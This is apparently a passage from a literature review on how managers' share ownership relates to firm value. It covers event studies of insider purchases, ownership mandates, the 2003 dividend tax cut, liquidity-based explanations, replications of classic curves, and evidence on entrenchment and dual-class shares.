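A small purchase stops adding value at a stake of about 53% in the unrestricted version and 39% in the restricted one. The second figure is close to the 37.6% peak of the 1986 inverted-U curve. But three-quarters of the purchases started from stakes below 29%, so the negative reactions in the table depend heavily on the shape of the formula.

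A simpler regression splits the sample at the median stake, 13.8%. Below the median, each percentage point that insiders bought raised the share price by about 0.70% (*p* = 0.02). Above it, the effect was 0.83 percentage points lower (*p* = 0.01), or about −0.13%. This is decent evidence that purchases help less when insiders already own a lot, but much weaker evidence that they do harm, because the test compares the effect at large stakes with the effect at small ones, not with zero.

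The effect is also far smaller than in the cross-sections. On the arch-shaped curve fitted to the 1986 data, the first percentage point of insider ownership adds about 0.03 to Q, which is 3% of the value of a debt-free firm with a Q of 1. The price reaction to such a purchase is about 0.5%. The reaction may be smaller because investors expected some of the purchases or doubted that the insiders would keep the shares. Unmeasured factors that affect both ownership and Q in the 1986 data would also produce this gap.

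### Signals and corrections

McConnell and colleagues tested two explanations in which the larger stake does not itself raise the firm's value. One draws on Demsetz's argument that ownership suits the firm. The firm's circumstances may have changed so that its insiders owned too little, and they were raising their stake to the level that now suited it.

To check this, they used the regression of Himmelberg and colleagues to predict how much insiders of each firm should own. The median group of buyers already owned slightly more than predicted, and insiders bought less where they fell further short of the prediction. Price reactions were not significantly related to the shortfall either. However, the main version of the prediction uses firm fixed effects, so it stays close to what the firm's insiders have owned in the past. Insiders who had owned too little for years would not appear to be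 short. Versions without firm effects don't have this problem, and in most of them the buyers also appeared to own too much.

The other explanation is that investors take a purchase as a sign that the shares are cheap. A larger purchase should then be a stronger sign, but reactions were not significantly related to purchase size, measured either as a fraction of the company (*p* = 0.71) or in dollars (*p* = 0.62). McConnell and colleagues also report that analysts raised their earnings forecasts after purchases by insiders with small stakes and lowered them after purchases by insiders with large ones.

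These tests don't rule out signalling. For the median purchase at the median stake, the estimated equation accounts for a price rise of only about 0.06%, while the typical reaction is several times larger. Much of the reaction must therefore come from something other than the number of shares bought, and the mere fact that an insider is buying is an obvious candidate. McConnell and colleagues accept that investors learn something from these trades.

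Signalling might also explain why the reaction weakens at higher stakes. Buying 0.5% of the company doubles a 0.5% holding but hardly changes a 30% holding. If investors pay attention to the proportional change, they will react less to the second purchase, even if incentives have no effect on value. A price that falls when insiders buy is harder to explain by signalling, but the evidence for that part of the curve is the weakest.

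### Large rises and large falls

Buying 0.15% of a firm's shares hardly changes a manager's incentives. In *Managerial Ownership Dynamics and Firm Value*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2008) looked at years in which the combined stake of officers and directors rose or fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Their sample has about 28,000 annual observations of 4,900 American firms from 1988 to 2003, excluding firms with dual-class shares. It covers nearly the whole range of ownership. The average stake was 22%, and insiders held a majority in about 12% of the observations.

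Large falls in managerial ownership (5,959) outnumbered large rises (3,454). Managers tended to sell after their company's shares had done well. Large rises were more likely when a firm had trouble raising money, perhaps because managers then invested their own money or accepted shares instead of cash.

Investors learn the full extent of these changes only when the company publishes its proxy statement after the year ends. Fahlenbrach and Stulz therefore compared the change in ownership in one year with the change in Q over the next. A later increase in Q cannot cause an earlier purchase, although a manager who expects the increase can still buy shares in advance.

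After a large increase in ownership (the median was 5.2 percentage points), Q rose by 0.061 (standard error 0.023), about 5% of the median Q of 1.18 among these firms. After a large decrease, Q at first seemed to drop by 0.085. But managers sell after high share returns, and Q tends to fall after high returns whether they sell or not. Once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for earlier share returns, the drop shrank to 0.015, which is not statistically significant.

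This result does not show that managers can sell without harming the firm. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a large decrease runs from −0.060 to +0.030, so a loss nearly as big as the gain from a large increase is just possible. Managers also choose when to sell. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that they sell once the firm is established and their reputation is good, when a large stake matters less, so a forced sale in a young firm could have a different effect.

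For 1996 to 2003, they could separate the increases by source. Purchases by officers, on the market or directly from the company, were followed by a higher Q the next year, but increases in directors' holdings were not. This fits the idea that incentives matter most for the people who run the firm, although Morck and colleagues had found similar patterns for both groups.

The relation was strongest when officers' options vested, giving them the right to exercise the options. A 5-point increase from vesting went with a rise in Q of about 0.13, compared with 0.06 for purchases. Inside knowledge does not easily explain this, because companies normally set vesting dates when they grant the options, a median of two years ahead for officers. Incentives do not easily explain it either, because the officers already held the options, so vesting changed their interest in the share price much less than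 a purchase of the same size would have.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for the downward part of the curve. If too much ownership entrenches managers, further increases should lower Q in firms where insiders already own a lot. But the effect of a change in ownership did not depend significantly on the starting level. When they divided the firms into five groups by ownership, no group showed a significant loss of value after insiders added to their shares. With industry effects instead of firm effects, two groups showed a significant gain. One of these had stakes of roughly 22% to 40%, judging from the distribution in the whole sample. A gain in that range conflicts with the 1988 curve only near the bottom of the range and with the 1986 arch only near the top.

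### Boards that order executives to hold stock

Inside knowledge is less of a problem when someone other than the manager decides that she must own more stock. In the early 1990s many American boards set a minimum value of stock that their executives had to hold. Campbell Soup, for example, announced in 1993 that about 70 executives would have to own stock worth between half and three times their salaries. In *Performance Consequences of Mandatory Increases in Executive Stock Ownership*, Core and Larcker (2002) studied 195 firms that adopted such plans. Chief executives typically had to own stock worth four times their salaries, and other top executives two and a half times, within about five years.

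The firms had a reason to adopt the plans. In the two years before adoption, their industry-adjusted share returns were on average 4.5 percentage points lower than those of firms without plans. Their chief executives also held about 36% less stock relative to salary than chief executives at other firms, after adjusting for firm size, risk, growth prospects and industry.

Two years after firms adopted a plan, their chief executives' holdings had risen by an average of 14% relative to what the firms' characteristics predicted. Holdings had fallen by 9% in firms that started with a similar shortfall but had no plan. Adopting firms also earned higher profits, as a percentage of assets, than matched firms that had been equally profitable before the plan. The difference averaged 1.2 percentage points in the first year and 1.8 over two years, but the medians were only 0.5 and 0.8, so a minority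 of firms accounted for much of the improvement.

The evidence from share prices is less clear. Prices barely moved in the three days around the announcement. Over the first six months of the announcement year, the adopting firms' shares beat those of similar companies by 3.8%, but the differences over one and two years were not statistically significant. Core and Larcker suggest that large shareholders may have heard of the plans early, or that investors needed to see the results.

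Private information is an unlikely explanation for the better profits, because executives who expected good news would have bought shares before the announcement without an order from the board. A more serious problem is that a board worried about poor returns may make other changes at the same time, and these could also explain the improvement. In 70 of the firms, the chief executive already owned more stock than predicted and did not have to buy any under the plan. If the additional stock had caused the improvement, one would expect these firms to have gained less than the others, but Core and Larcker found no evidence that they performed significantly worse. However, the results mostly held when Core and Larcker removed the 38 firms where both the chief executive and the other executives already owned more than predicted.

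The stakes are tiny percentages of a company's stock. A chief executive with a salary of $800,000 would need $3.2 million of stock, which is 0.16% of a $2 billion company. The study therefore concerns the lowest levels of ownership, where convergence of interests should be strongest and a manager's votes give almost no control.

Brisley, Cai and Nguyen, in *Required CEO Stock Ownership*, report the opposite result for chief executives subject to such a requirement. These executives then made their firms safer by buying unrelated businesses, borrowing less and spending less on research. Performance and market value fell, and the declines were linked to the firms that had reduced their risk. A requirement can therefore harm a firm because the executive dislikes risk, even when it gives her hardly any votes.

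### The 2003 tax cut

In 2003 the United States cut taxes on dividends. A manager with 10% of the shares receives 10 cents of each dollar her company pays in dividends. If the tax on those dividends falls from about 35% to 15%, she keeps 8.5 cents instead of 6.5. The tax cut makes her stake more valuable, as if she had bought more shares, but she did not choose when it happened and she has the same number of votes.

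Sun (2015) used the tax cut to estimate the effect of ownership on performance by difference-in-differences, comparing the change in performance at firms whose managers gained a lot from the cut with the change at firms whose managers gained little. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all firms equally in 2003, such as a recovering economy. Performance improved, and the improvement was largest at intermediate levels of managerial ownership. It was also larger in firms with worse conflicts between managers and shareholders and in firms whose governance was weak in other ways.

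This hump relates the gain from a stronger incentive to the manager's stake, whereas the familiar curve relates the level of firm value to that stake. The gain can shrink at high levels of ownership without becoming a loss. A manager with 1% of the shares gets little from the tax cut, and one with 60% already had strong reasons to avoid waste, so the largest response could come from those in between. An entrenched manager might also respond less. But the tax cut gave nobody more votes, so it cannot be used to test what happens when a manager gains them.

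The comparison also assumes that, apart from changing managers' incentives, the tax cut affected firms with high and low managerial ownership in the same way. That is debatable, because lower dividend taxes can make it cheaper to raise money from shareholders, and firms with large managerial stakes tend to be smaller and may need the money more.

Ma, in *Payout Taxation and Corporate Investment*, used the same tax cut to study innovation. Stronger incentives led firms to invest more in innovation and produce more of it. But managers also had more of their own wealth at risk, which limited the amount of innovation and shifted it towards safer, more incremental projects. As with the ownership requirements, a larger financial interest had a drawback that did not depend on managers' voting power.

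### When outsiders put little pressure on managers

The entrenchment explanation implies that the curve should be most visible where nothing else restrains managers. Kim and Lu (2009), in *CEO Share Ownership and Firm Valuation*, tested this with 19,729 annual observations of 2,482 American firms from 1992 to 2006. They relied on changes within each firm over time because they had no outside event to use. They measured outside pressure by how competitive the firm's industry was and how concentrated its institutional shareholding was in a few large investors, who have more reason to watch the manager.

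Kim and Lu at first found no relation between Q and the combined stake of the top executives, just as Himmelberg and colleagues had. They then noticed that the database, which covers up to five executives per firm, had the same number every year for only 99 of the firms. If a firm lists five executives one year and three the next, their combined stake appears to fall even if nobody has sold a share. When Kim and Lu kept only the years with all five executives, they found a statistically significant hump-shaped relation, even with firm fixed effects.

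The hump appeared only in firms under weak outside pressure. Where pressure was strong, Q was not significantly related to the stakes of chief executives or other top executives. Kim and Lu conclude that strong outsiders make sure the chief executive owns an amount that suits the firm. Under weak pressure, they argue, she can influence her own pay and holdings, so her stake may be too small or too large. Another possibility is that competition and watchful investors already prevent most waste, which leaves little for ownership to improve or worsen.

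The hump-shaped relation between ownership and firm value remained after several attempts to deal with reverse causation, including using the previous year's ownership. With the instruments of Himmelberg and colleagues, it no longer appeared in either group of firms, but it did appear among the firms under the weakest pressure. The average chief executive held 2.8% of the shares, so at most 11% of the observations can have been stakes of 25% or more, and the real proportion was probably much lower. The data are therefore better suited to measuring the rise in firm value than the fall at larger stakes.

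### Better evidence for the rise than for the fall

Several kinds of change in ownership provide evidence that a larger stake raises value when ownership is low. Share prices rose more when insiders with small stakes bought, Q rose after large increases in officers' holdings, and profits rose after boards imposed minimum holdings. Each result has a possible explanation other than incentives, but no single alternative explains them all. Inside knowledge, for instance, might explain the price rises after insiders bought, but not the effects of a tax cut. The causal effect is probably real on average but much smaller than the early cross-sections implied. The findings of Brisley and colleagues suggest that it can reverse when the manager fears for her own wealth.

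The evidence that larger stakes eventually lower firm value is weaker than the evidence that they first raise it. McConnell and colleagues found a weaker share-price reaction to insider purchases at high stakes, but got a clearly negative reaction only by extrapolating. Fahlenbrach and Stulz had many more firms with large stakes and found no decline. Kim and Lu found that value rose and then fell as managers' stakes grew within the same firm, but they did not have an outside cause for the changes in ownership.

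Managers' reluctance to take risks could also make firm value fall as their stake grows. To isolate the effect of votes, researchers would therefore need an event that gave managers more votes without changing their financial stake. The 2003 tax cut increased their financial stake but not their votes.

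## What happens to the curve in wider samples

Most studies of managerial ownership have relied on samples of large companies, like the 371 industrial firms in the 1988 study. The typical listed company is much smaller. *Insider ownership and firm value* (Basu, Paeglis and Toffanin, 2020) covers nearly every listed American firm outside finance and utilities, and its median firm had assets of about $420 million. In samples this wide, the initial rise in the curve disappears, and firms whose managers own more are generally worth less.

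### A falling line

Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues (2018), in *Why are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?*, wrote a program that reads the holdings of officers and directors from companies' proxy statements. Together with older data, this gave them 56,903 annual observations of 8,049 American firms from 1988 to 2015, excluding banks, utilities and firms with dual-class shares. The program's figures had a correlation of 0.98 with hand-collected figures from a commercial database, for firms covered by both. The later journal version, Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues (2021), has the same main findings.

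They ran a separate regression for each year and averaged the slopes, and also ran a pooled regression on all the years together. The table shows the 2018 estimates of the change in Q per percentage point of ownership. An asterisk marks slopes significant at the 5% level.

| Managers' stake | All firms, yearly average | 500 largest, yearly average | 500 largest, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | −0.017* | +0.009* | −0.006 |
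| 5–25% | −0.007* | +0.005* | +0.005 |
| Above 25% | 0.000 | −0.008* | −0.007* |

In the full sample, a firm whose managers own 25% has a Q about 0.23 lower than a similar firm whose managers own no shares, and beyond 25% the line is flat. Research spending left off the balance sheet is unlikely to explain the decline, because the slope was still clearly negative (*t* = −3.98) when Fabisik and colleagues used a version of Q that counts estimated intangible capital among the firm's assets.

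Among the 500 largest firms, Q rises with ownership up to 25% and then falls. Fabisik and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier literature. It does match the rise and fall that McConnell and Servaes found, although Q peaks at a lower level of ownership, but it contradicts the 1988 curve, which fell between 5% and 25% and then rose. The result is also not robust. In the pooled regression, only the fall above 25% is significant, and when Fabisik and colleagues used the firms actually in the Fortune 500, with about half as many observations, most of the estimates were insignificant.

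### How success could lead to small stakes

Their explanation starts before a company is listed. Fahlenbrach (2019), in *Why Are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?*, sets it out in steps:

1. Insiders own more of the company when it first sells shares to the public than they want to own in the long run, because most of their wealth is in one firm.
2. They would like to sell, but how easily they can depends on how liquid the shares are, meaning how quickly someone can sell a lot of them without pushing the price down.
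3. Successful companies attract investors and analysts, so their shares become liquid. Their insiders sell, and the company ends up with a high Q and a low managerial stake.
4. The shares of companies that struggle stay illiquid. Their insiders cannot sell on acceptable terms, so the company ends up with a low Q and a high managerial stake.

Suppose two firms list with insiders holding half the shares. The first does well, its Q reaches 2.5, and the insiders sell down to 10%. The second stagnates with a Q of 1. Its insiders still hold 45%, worth $20 million, but only $50,000 of the shares change hands on an average day. If they sold $5,000 of shares a day, a tenth of that volume, they would need 4,000 trading days, or about 16 years, to get out. In a regression on these two firms, Q would fall by 0.043 for each additional percentage point of insider ownership, although ownership affected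 neither firm's value.

This conflicts with Demsetz's view that firms end up with the ownership that suits them. In a summary for general readers, EPFL's *Why Are Firms With More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?* explains that many managers hold large stakes because they could not sell, not because the firm wanted them to. The model of Coles and colleagues, in which every firm already has its best ownership, would not describe such firms well.

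### Testing the links

Fabisik and colleagues measured liquidity in two ways. The first, the Amihud measure, divides each day's price change by the dollar value of that day's trading and averages the result over the year. A high value means the shares are illiquid, because a given amount of trading moves the price a lot. The second combines the share's volatility with the proportion of days on which its price did not change. They calculated the fraction of each firm's listed years, going back as far as 1963, in which its shares were in the most liquid quarter of the market.

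They then compared the quarters of observations with the most and least liquid histories. On the Amihud measure, a firm with a liquid history had a Q about 0.24 higher if its managers owned 25% than if they owned nothing. In the illiquid group, the same difference in ownership went with a Q about 0.12 lower. The negative relation among illiquid firms appeared with both measures and both kinds of regression. The evidence for an arch among liquid firms is weaker. With the second measure, neither ownership coefficient was significant, and in the pooled Amihud regression the squared term was far from significant (*t* = −0.71).

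Fabisik and colleagues' explanation also predicts that Q should be higher in firms whose insiders have sold more, and they found that it was. A fall in managers' ownership from 30% to 10% since the firm first appeared in the data was associated with a Q about 0.07 higher. The difference was 0.11 among firms they could follow from their listing. But this test cannot distinguish their explanation from entrenchment, because if large stakes protect bad managers, firms should also gain value when those stakes shrink.

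The explanation depends more directly on whether liquidity leads insiders to sell. Firms whose shares had ranked in the most liquid quarter every year had managerial stakes 11 to 13 percentage points lower than firms whose shares had never ranked there, after controlling for size, risk and other characteristics. Fahlenbrach and Stulz had already found that few firm characteristics other than share returns and liquidity were related to large insider sales. But insider sales could also increase liquidity, because they make more shares available for others to trade. Fabisik and colleagues therefore studied two trading-rule changes that made shares more liquid for reasons unrelated to any firm's managers.

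In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reformed trading on Nasdaq, where researchers suspected that weak competition between dealers kept trading costs high. The reforms narrowed the gap in trading costs between Nasdaq and the other two main exchanges. Over the next few years, managers' ownership fell by about 1.5 percentage points more in Nasdaq firms than in firms on the other exchanges (*t* = −3.35). With controls for the firms' earlier characteristics, the difference was 1.4 points (*t* = −2.08), and no such difference appeared in the year before the reforms.

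The second change came in 2000 and 2001, when the exchanges switched from quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar to decimals. Trading costs fell most for large, actively traded firms, so Fabisik and colleagues compared the largest third of firms with the smallest third. Managers' ownership fell by 1.4 points more in the large firms in the year of the change (*t* = −2.34) and by 1.1 points more in the next year (*t* = −1.85). Over the whole period after the change, though, the difference was not statistically significant. Large and small firms also fared very differently after the internet bubble burst, which makes this comparison less convincing than the one between exchanges.

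The Nasdaq result is good evidence that liquidity reduces managers' ownership, but the effect is small compared with average stakes of more than 20% at the time. It also tests only that link. For the other link, Fabisik and colleagues show that firms with a long record of fast sales growth have more liquid shares and a higher Q. Q was 1.1 higher for a firm that had been in the fastest-growing quarter every year than for one that had never been in it. The results for past profits fit this pattern less well, since firms with a history of low profits had more liquid shares than others in the main regressions using the Amihud measure.

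### Repeating four well-known studies

Basu and colleagues collected ownership figures by hand for 2004, 2009 and 2014. Their 7,706 annual observations cover 98% of the firms that met their criteria. They matched each ownership figure with financial data for the year before, the same year and the year after. They measured ownership by voting rights and, unlike Fabisik and colleagues, kept firms with dual-class shares.

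With these data, Basu and colleagues tried to replicate four of the most cited studies on the subject. Three were the studies by Morck, McConnell and Himmelberg, each with co-authors. The fourth, by Agrawal and Knoeber in 1996, had found that Q rose with insider ownership in 383 very large firms. For each study, they ran the same regression first on firms similar to the original ones, then on all firms.

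| Study repeated | Firms similar to the original | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues | No significant slope up to 25%, then down | Down to 25%, then no significant slope |
| McConnell and Servaes, size in dollars | Almost level at first, then down | No significant relation |
| McConnell and Servaes, size in logarithms | Arch with a peak at 17% | Shallow dip, not significant at the 5% level |
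| Agrawal and Knoeber | Arch with a peak at 23%, not significant at the 5% level | Down to 45%, then up |
| Himmelberg and colleagues | Usually nothing significant | Down to 45%, then up |

None of the original curves was fully replicated. Basu and colleagues retested the 1988 study by Morck and colleagues on the Fortune 500 at the end of 2003. The slopes for ownership up to 5% and from 5% to 25% were insignificant, with signs opposite to the originals. Above 25%, where Morck and colleagues had found a slight recovery, Q fell by 0.008 per percentage point of ownership (*t* = −4.04).

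Himmelberg and colleagues used a random sample, so Basu and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 398 firms each. They first left out the smallest third of firms, because the original study had lost many small firms. In about 63% of the draws, neither coefficient of the quadratic was significant. When they used all the firms at once, both coefficients were highly significant, and firm value fell and then rose as managerial ownership increased. This suggests that a few hundred firms are often too few to detect the relation, which is another reason not to treat the insignificant 1999 results as evidence that no relation exists.

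These are not exact repetitions. The data needed to estimate the replacement cost of assets are no longer available, so Basu and colleagues used book values instead. Making the same substitution in the original 1988 data, which Morck supplied, did not change the conclusions much. The new samples also come from a different period, so differences from the original results may reflect changes in American companies since the 1980s as well as the choice of firms.

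### Size in dollars or in logarithms

The two rows for McConnell and Servaes in the table differ only in how the regression controls for firm size. The original study measured size in dollars, while many recent studies use the logarithm, which treats every doubling of size as an equal step.

If a sample includes firms with assets of $100 million, $400 million and $50 billion, a regression that controls for size in dollars treats the first two as practically the same size, because the gap between them is less than 1% of the gap between the second and third. In natural logarithms, the gaps are 1.4 and 4.8, so the regression can take account of both.

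A dollar measure groups together firms with very different levels of insider ownership. Insiders held less than 5% of the shares in 7.5% of the smallest third of firms, 25% of the middle third and 60% of the largest third. If Q also differs between small and medium-sized firms, and the control does not capture the difference in size, the regression will attribute part of the difference in Q to ownership.

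Basu and colleagues found almost no relation between ownership and Q in the full sample when they measured firm size in dollars. When they used the logarithm of size instead, a dip appeared in the full sample, and the arch among the larger firms became clearer. This seemingly technical choice changed the curve's apparent shape, but the improvement was modest. The dip was significant at most at the 10% level, and the rise at the start of the arch was still not significant (*t* = 1.16).

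### A curve made of different firms

Basu and colleagues also estimated the curve without assuming that it was a straight line or a quadratic. They estimated Q at each level of ownership by giving the most weight to firms with similar stakes. Without any controls, Q in the full sample rose until insiders owned about 20%, fell until they owned about 85% and then rose again. After Basu and colleagues controlled for the logarithm of firm size, Q fell until insiders owned about 65% and then rose.

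The first curve rises because the mix of firms changes along it. At low levels of ownership most firms are very large, and these tend to have a low Q. As ownership increases, medium-sized firms with a higher Q take their place. An invented example shows how this can hide what happens within each group:

| | Q at a 2% stake | Q at a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Medium-sized firms | 2.1 | 2.0 |
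| Average of all firms | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Q falls as ownership rises in both groups. Average Q across the two groups rises because 80% of the firms with 2% managerial stakes are large, compared with 20% of the firms with 20% stakes.

With the control for size, Q fell and then rose in small firms, recently listed firms and firms outside the main share indexes. In the oldest third of firms, it fell throughout. Firms in the indexes, which most earlier studies had used, showed no clear pattern. Even in the largest third, Q fell until insiders owned about 80%. The arch that reappears in some regressions on large firms therefore depends partly on the formula and on which large firms are sampled. Basu and colleagues present these results as graphs without discussing statistical significance, so small bends in the curves deserve little weight.

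The upper ends of the curves are also based on different numbers of firms. Insiders held more than 40% of the shares in about 22% of the firms outside the indexes, but in only 5.5% of those inside, so a study of index firms provides a lot of evidence about low ownership but very little about majority control.

### Firms that later disappeared

Basu and colleagues used Morck's original data and found another way the sample matters. They identified 331 of the 371 firms, and 140 of these still existed in 2003. They repeated the 1988 regression for officers' stakes, separately for the firms that survived and those that did not.

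| Officers' stake | Change in Q per point, 140 survivors | Change in Q per point, 191 non-survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | +0.002 | +0.064 |
| 5–25% | −0.004 | −0.021 |
| Above 25% | −0.002 | +0.005 |

The 1988 shape appears only among the firms that later disappeared. None of the six slopes is statistically significant, partly because the sample was already small before it was split. The contrast is clearer in Agrawal and Knoeber's data, where Q rose and then fell with ownership among firms that were gone by 2003, but fell and then rose among survivors. The bend is statistically significant in both groups.

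Basu and colleagues do not claim to know why. A listed firm can disappear because it fails or because another company buys it, and these outcomes have almost opposite implications for entrenchment. If most of the firms disappeared in takeovers, their managers were not very secure, at least in the long run. Nobody in 1980 could have sorted the firms by whether they would survive, and ownership may itself have affected survival, so the split is more useful for showing how sensitive the curve is than for explaining it.

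### Other periods and countries

*Were the Good Old Days That Good?* (Holderness, Kroszner and Sheehan, 1999) compared listed American firms in 1935 and 1995 and found that the average managerial stake had risen from 13% to 21%. In the 1995 data, the three slopes had the same signs as in the 1988 study, but according to a survey by Basu and colleagues, only the rise up to 5% was significant. Among the survey's 49 American studies, most that used large or index-listed firms found that firm value rose and then fell as managers' stakes grew. The few that used random samples or smaller firms often found no significant relation, or a fall followed by a rise.

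In *Managerial Ownership and the Performance of Firms*, Short and Keasey (1999) found that firm value in Britain rises, falls and rises again as managers own more shares, as in the 1988 study, but that the fall begins at a higher level of ownership. They suggested that British managers need more shares to become entrenched because institutional investors watch them more closely and they have less freedom to defend themselves against takeovers. In *Ownership structure, managerial behavior and corporate value*, Davies, Hillier and McColgan (2005) fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to British data. This curve can change direction up to four times, so it can match a more complicated relation, but it can also fit random variation more easily.

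Kaserer and Moldenhauer (2008) reported that Q was higher in German firms where insiders owned more. The doctoral thesis *Two essays in corporate finance* found that Q first fell and then rose with managers' ownership in a sample of Indian manufacturers in 2001–2002, much as in the wide American samples. Countries differ in their takeover rules, in how many firms are controlled by families and in how easily insiders can sell, so these results do not test one explanation against another, but they make it hard to believe that the turning points are the same everywhere.

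### What remains of the entrenchment explanation

The wider samples are strong evidence against a single curve for all firms, and against a decline that starts at 5%. In the full samples, Q falls from the beginning as managerial ownership rises. Among large firms, neither team found a significant fall between 5% and 25%, and Fabisik and colleagues found a significant rise in one regression.

The fall in the full samples is not good evidence for entrenchment, even though it seems to show that managerial ownership does more harm than Morck and colleagues thought. The fall is steepest when managers own less than 5%, where their votes protect them least. Fabisik and colleagues estimate it there at 0.017 per percentage point, and Basu and colleagues at 0.022. The liquidity explanation fits this pattern better, because insiders at successful firms may keep selling until they own very little.

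The entrenchment explanation has more support among large firms. Both teams found that once insiders own more than about 25%, Q falls by 0.007 or 0.008 for each additional percentage point. That threshold is within the range where Weston thought hostile bids became hopeless, so insiders' votes are a more plausible cause of this decline than of one starting at 5%. But the two results are not independent, because the samples share many firms, and they rest on a minority of large companies. A manager's reluctance to risk her own fortune could produce the same decline. Basu and colleagues' more flexible curves for index firms also do not show the decline clearly.

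Entrenchment could also be common in small firms without producing a visible bend in the curve. A founder who has 45% of the votes when her company lists is hard to remove from the first day. If she later sells down to 35%, she is still hard to remove, so Q need not change much. Detecting the effect of her votes would require comparing her firm with a similar one whose manager could be dismissed. That comparison could mislead, because a founder who cannot sell her shares is likely to be running a less successful firm to begin with.

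Entrenchment is still a plausible explanation for why Q falls at high levels of ownership in large companies with liquid shares. The relation between ownership and Q provides little support for applying that explanation to listed companies in general, because the relation changes with the firms in the sample and reflects how easily their insiders could sell.

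## Whether managers with more votes are harder to remove

The entrenchment explanation predicts that a manager with many votes will keep her job when a manager with few would lose it. Firm value is only indirect evidence of this, because many other things affect Tobin's Q. Researchers have tested the prediction more directly by studying which managers lose their jobs, which fight off takeover bids, and how share prices respond when an executive dies. Companies with dual-class shares allow a further test, because their insiders can have many votes without an equally large financial stake.

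### Dismissal after poor results

Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Ownership structure and top executive turnover*, found that, after allowing for share performance, companies whose officers and directors own more of the stock change their top executive less often. They also found that a change was more likely at companies with a large outside shareholder.

A low rate of departure doesn't prove entrenchment, since people who own a lot of a company may like running it. But Denis and colleagues also found that poor share performance raised the chance of a change by less where managers owned more, which is harder to explain that way. In a broad study of public companies by Jenter and Lewellen, cited by Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, the yearly chance that a chief executive left was about 8% in the best-performing tenth of companies and 18% in the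 worst. If large owners resigned less often because they enjoyed the work, their rates might be 4% and 14%, still ten points apart. If their votes protected them from dismissal, the rate would fall most after bad years, and the two rates might be 7% and 9%. The 1997 result from Denis and colleagues looks more like the second pattern.

Managers with more votes may be removed less often for a reason other than those votes. A board that has worked with a founder for twenty years may learn little about her ability from one bad year, and so have less reason to dismiss her.

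Denis and colleagues also report an unusually high rate of takeover activity in the twelve months before a top executive left. They conclude that ownership affects how boards supervise managers partly because it affects the threat of takeover. A manager's stake might therefore protect her even from a board she does not control, by discouraging bidders whose interest would have pushed the board to remove her.

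### Managers who accept a bid

*Agency Theory, Managerial Welfare, and Takeover Bid Resistance* (Walkling and Long, 1984) finds that managers resist a bid less when it makes them richer. The paper studies cash tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders.

A manager with more shares is better able to block a takeover bid but less inclined to. If a bidder offers 30% above the market price, a manager with $20 million of stock gains $6 million, which may well make up for a lost salary. A manager with $1 million of stock gains only $300,000 and has much more reason to fight the bid.

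### Share prices after sudden deaths

A sudden death removes an executive no matter how many votes she has, and poor company results are unlikely to have caused it. If the share price then rises, investors presumably think the company is worth more without her, which raises the question of why the board had not already replaced her.

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) examined 53 cases and found that share prices hardly moved on average, but that individual movements varied more than usual. Some deaths apparently raised the value of the company and others lowered it. The reaction was related to whether the executive had founded the company, a result that Morck and colleagues used to argue that founders are entrenched. The reaction was also related to the executive's talent and responsibilities, and to the cost of renegotiating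 or ending the employment contract. An executive can therefore be expensive to remove for reasons unrelated to votes.

Fifty-three deaths is a small sample, and only some of those who died were founders. A founder's death may also raise the share price merely because it makes a takeover possible.

Later evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond founders. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter (2024) found that many deaths of chief executives cause large changes in share price, and that the deaths of old chief executives tend to add value. The price changes also predicted later changes in operating performance, so investors seem to have known which executives were doing well. Jenter concludes that many chief executives reduce shareholder value. The average chief executive in Kim and Lu's sample owned only 2.8% of the company, so votes are probably not the main reason boards keep so many unsuitable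 people.

### Ten votes a share

In a typical American dual-class company, each share that the public can buy has one vote and each insider share has ten. If insiders own a fraction *s* of all the shares, and all of theirs are the ten-vote kind, their fraction of the votes is

10*s* / (1 + 9*s*)

Managers with 5% of the shares have 34% of the votes, those with just over 9% have half, and those with 20% have 71%. The rocket company SpaceX had these two kinds of shares when it listed in June 2026. Elon Musk held about 42% of the cash-flow rights and more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026).

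Many studies measure the difference between the two rights with a single number, the wedge, which is the insiders' percentage of the votes minus their percentage of the cash-flow rights. Three invented companies show why this can mislead:

| Company | Insiders' votes | Insiders' cash-flow rights | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| B | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

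Insiders at A and B have the same votes, so if B is worth less than A, the likely reason is that its insiders have less money at stake. If B is worth less than C, the likely reason is the votes. A study that uses only the wedge treats A and C as identical, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, treating insiders' votes and cash-flow rights as separate variables. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. In the ordinary regressions, firm value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their votes, as convergence of interests and entrenchment would predict.

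They then used instruments, such as whether a company had been named after a person, because value might affect share structure. The estimates stayed about the same size but became less precise. According to Adams and Ferreira, the effect of votes almost entirely lost its statistical significance, while the effect of cash-flow rights generally kept it. The instruments are also doubtful, because a company named after a person often still has its founder or the founder's family in charge, and that may affect its value directly.

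One group of companies in the study comes close to the comparison between A and B. Insiders in this group had a majority of the votes but a minority of the cash-flow rights, so their control was secure and only their financial stake varied. Three of the group's main results were statistically significant, all from the five regressions with instruments, and in each of them more cash-flow rights went with higher value. The instruments were weak here too.

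Masulis, Wang and Xie described in 2009 how the losses may arise. Where insiders had more votes relative to their cash-flow rights, chief executives earned more, the market reacted worse to the company's acquisitions, and outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash less. These patterns were stronger where insiders had a majority of the votes. But as Adams and Ferreira point out, the ratio of votes to cash-flow rights has the same defect as the wedge. In their 2008 survey of research from many countries, they concluded that much of the apparent harm from extra votes came from differences in cash-flow rights.

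### How long protected chief executives last

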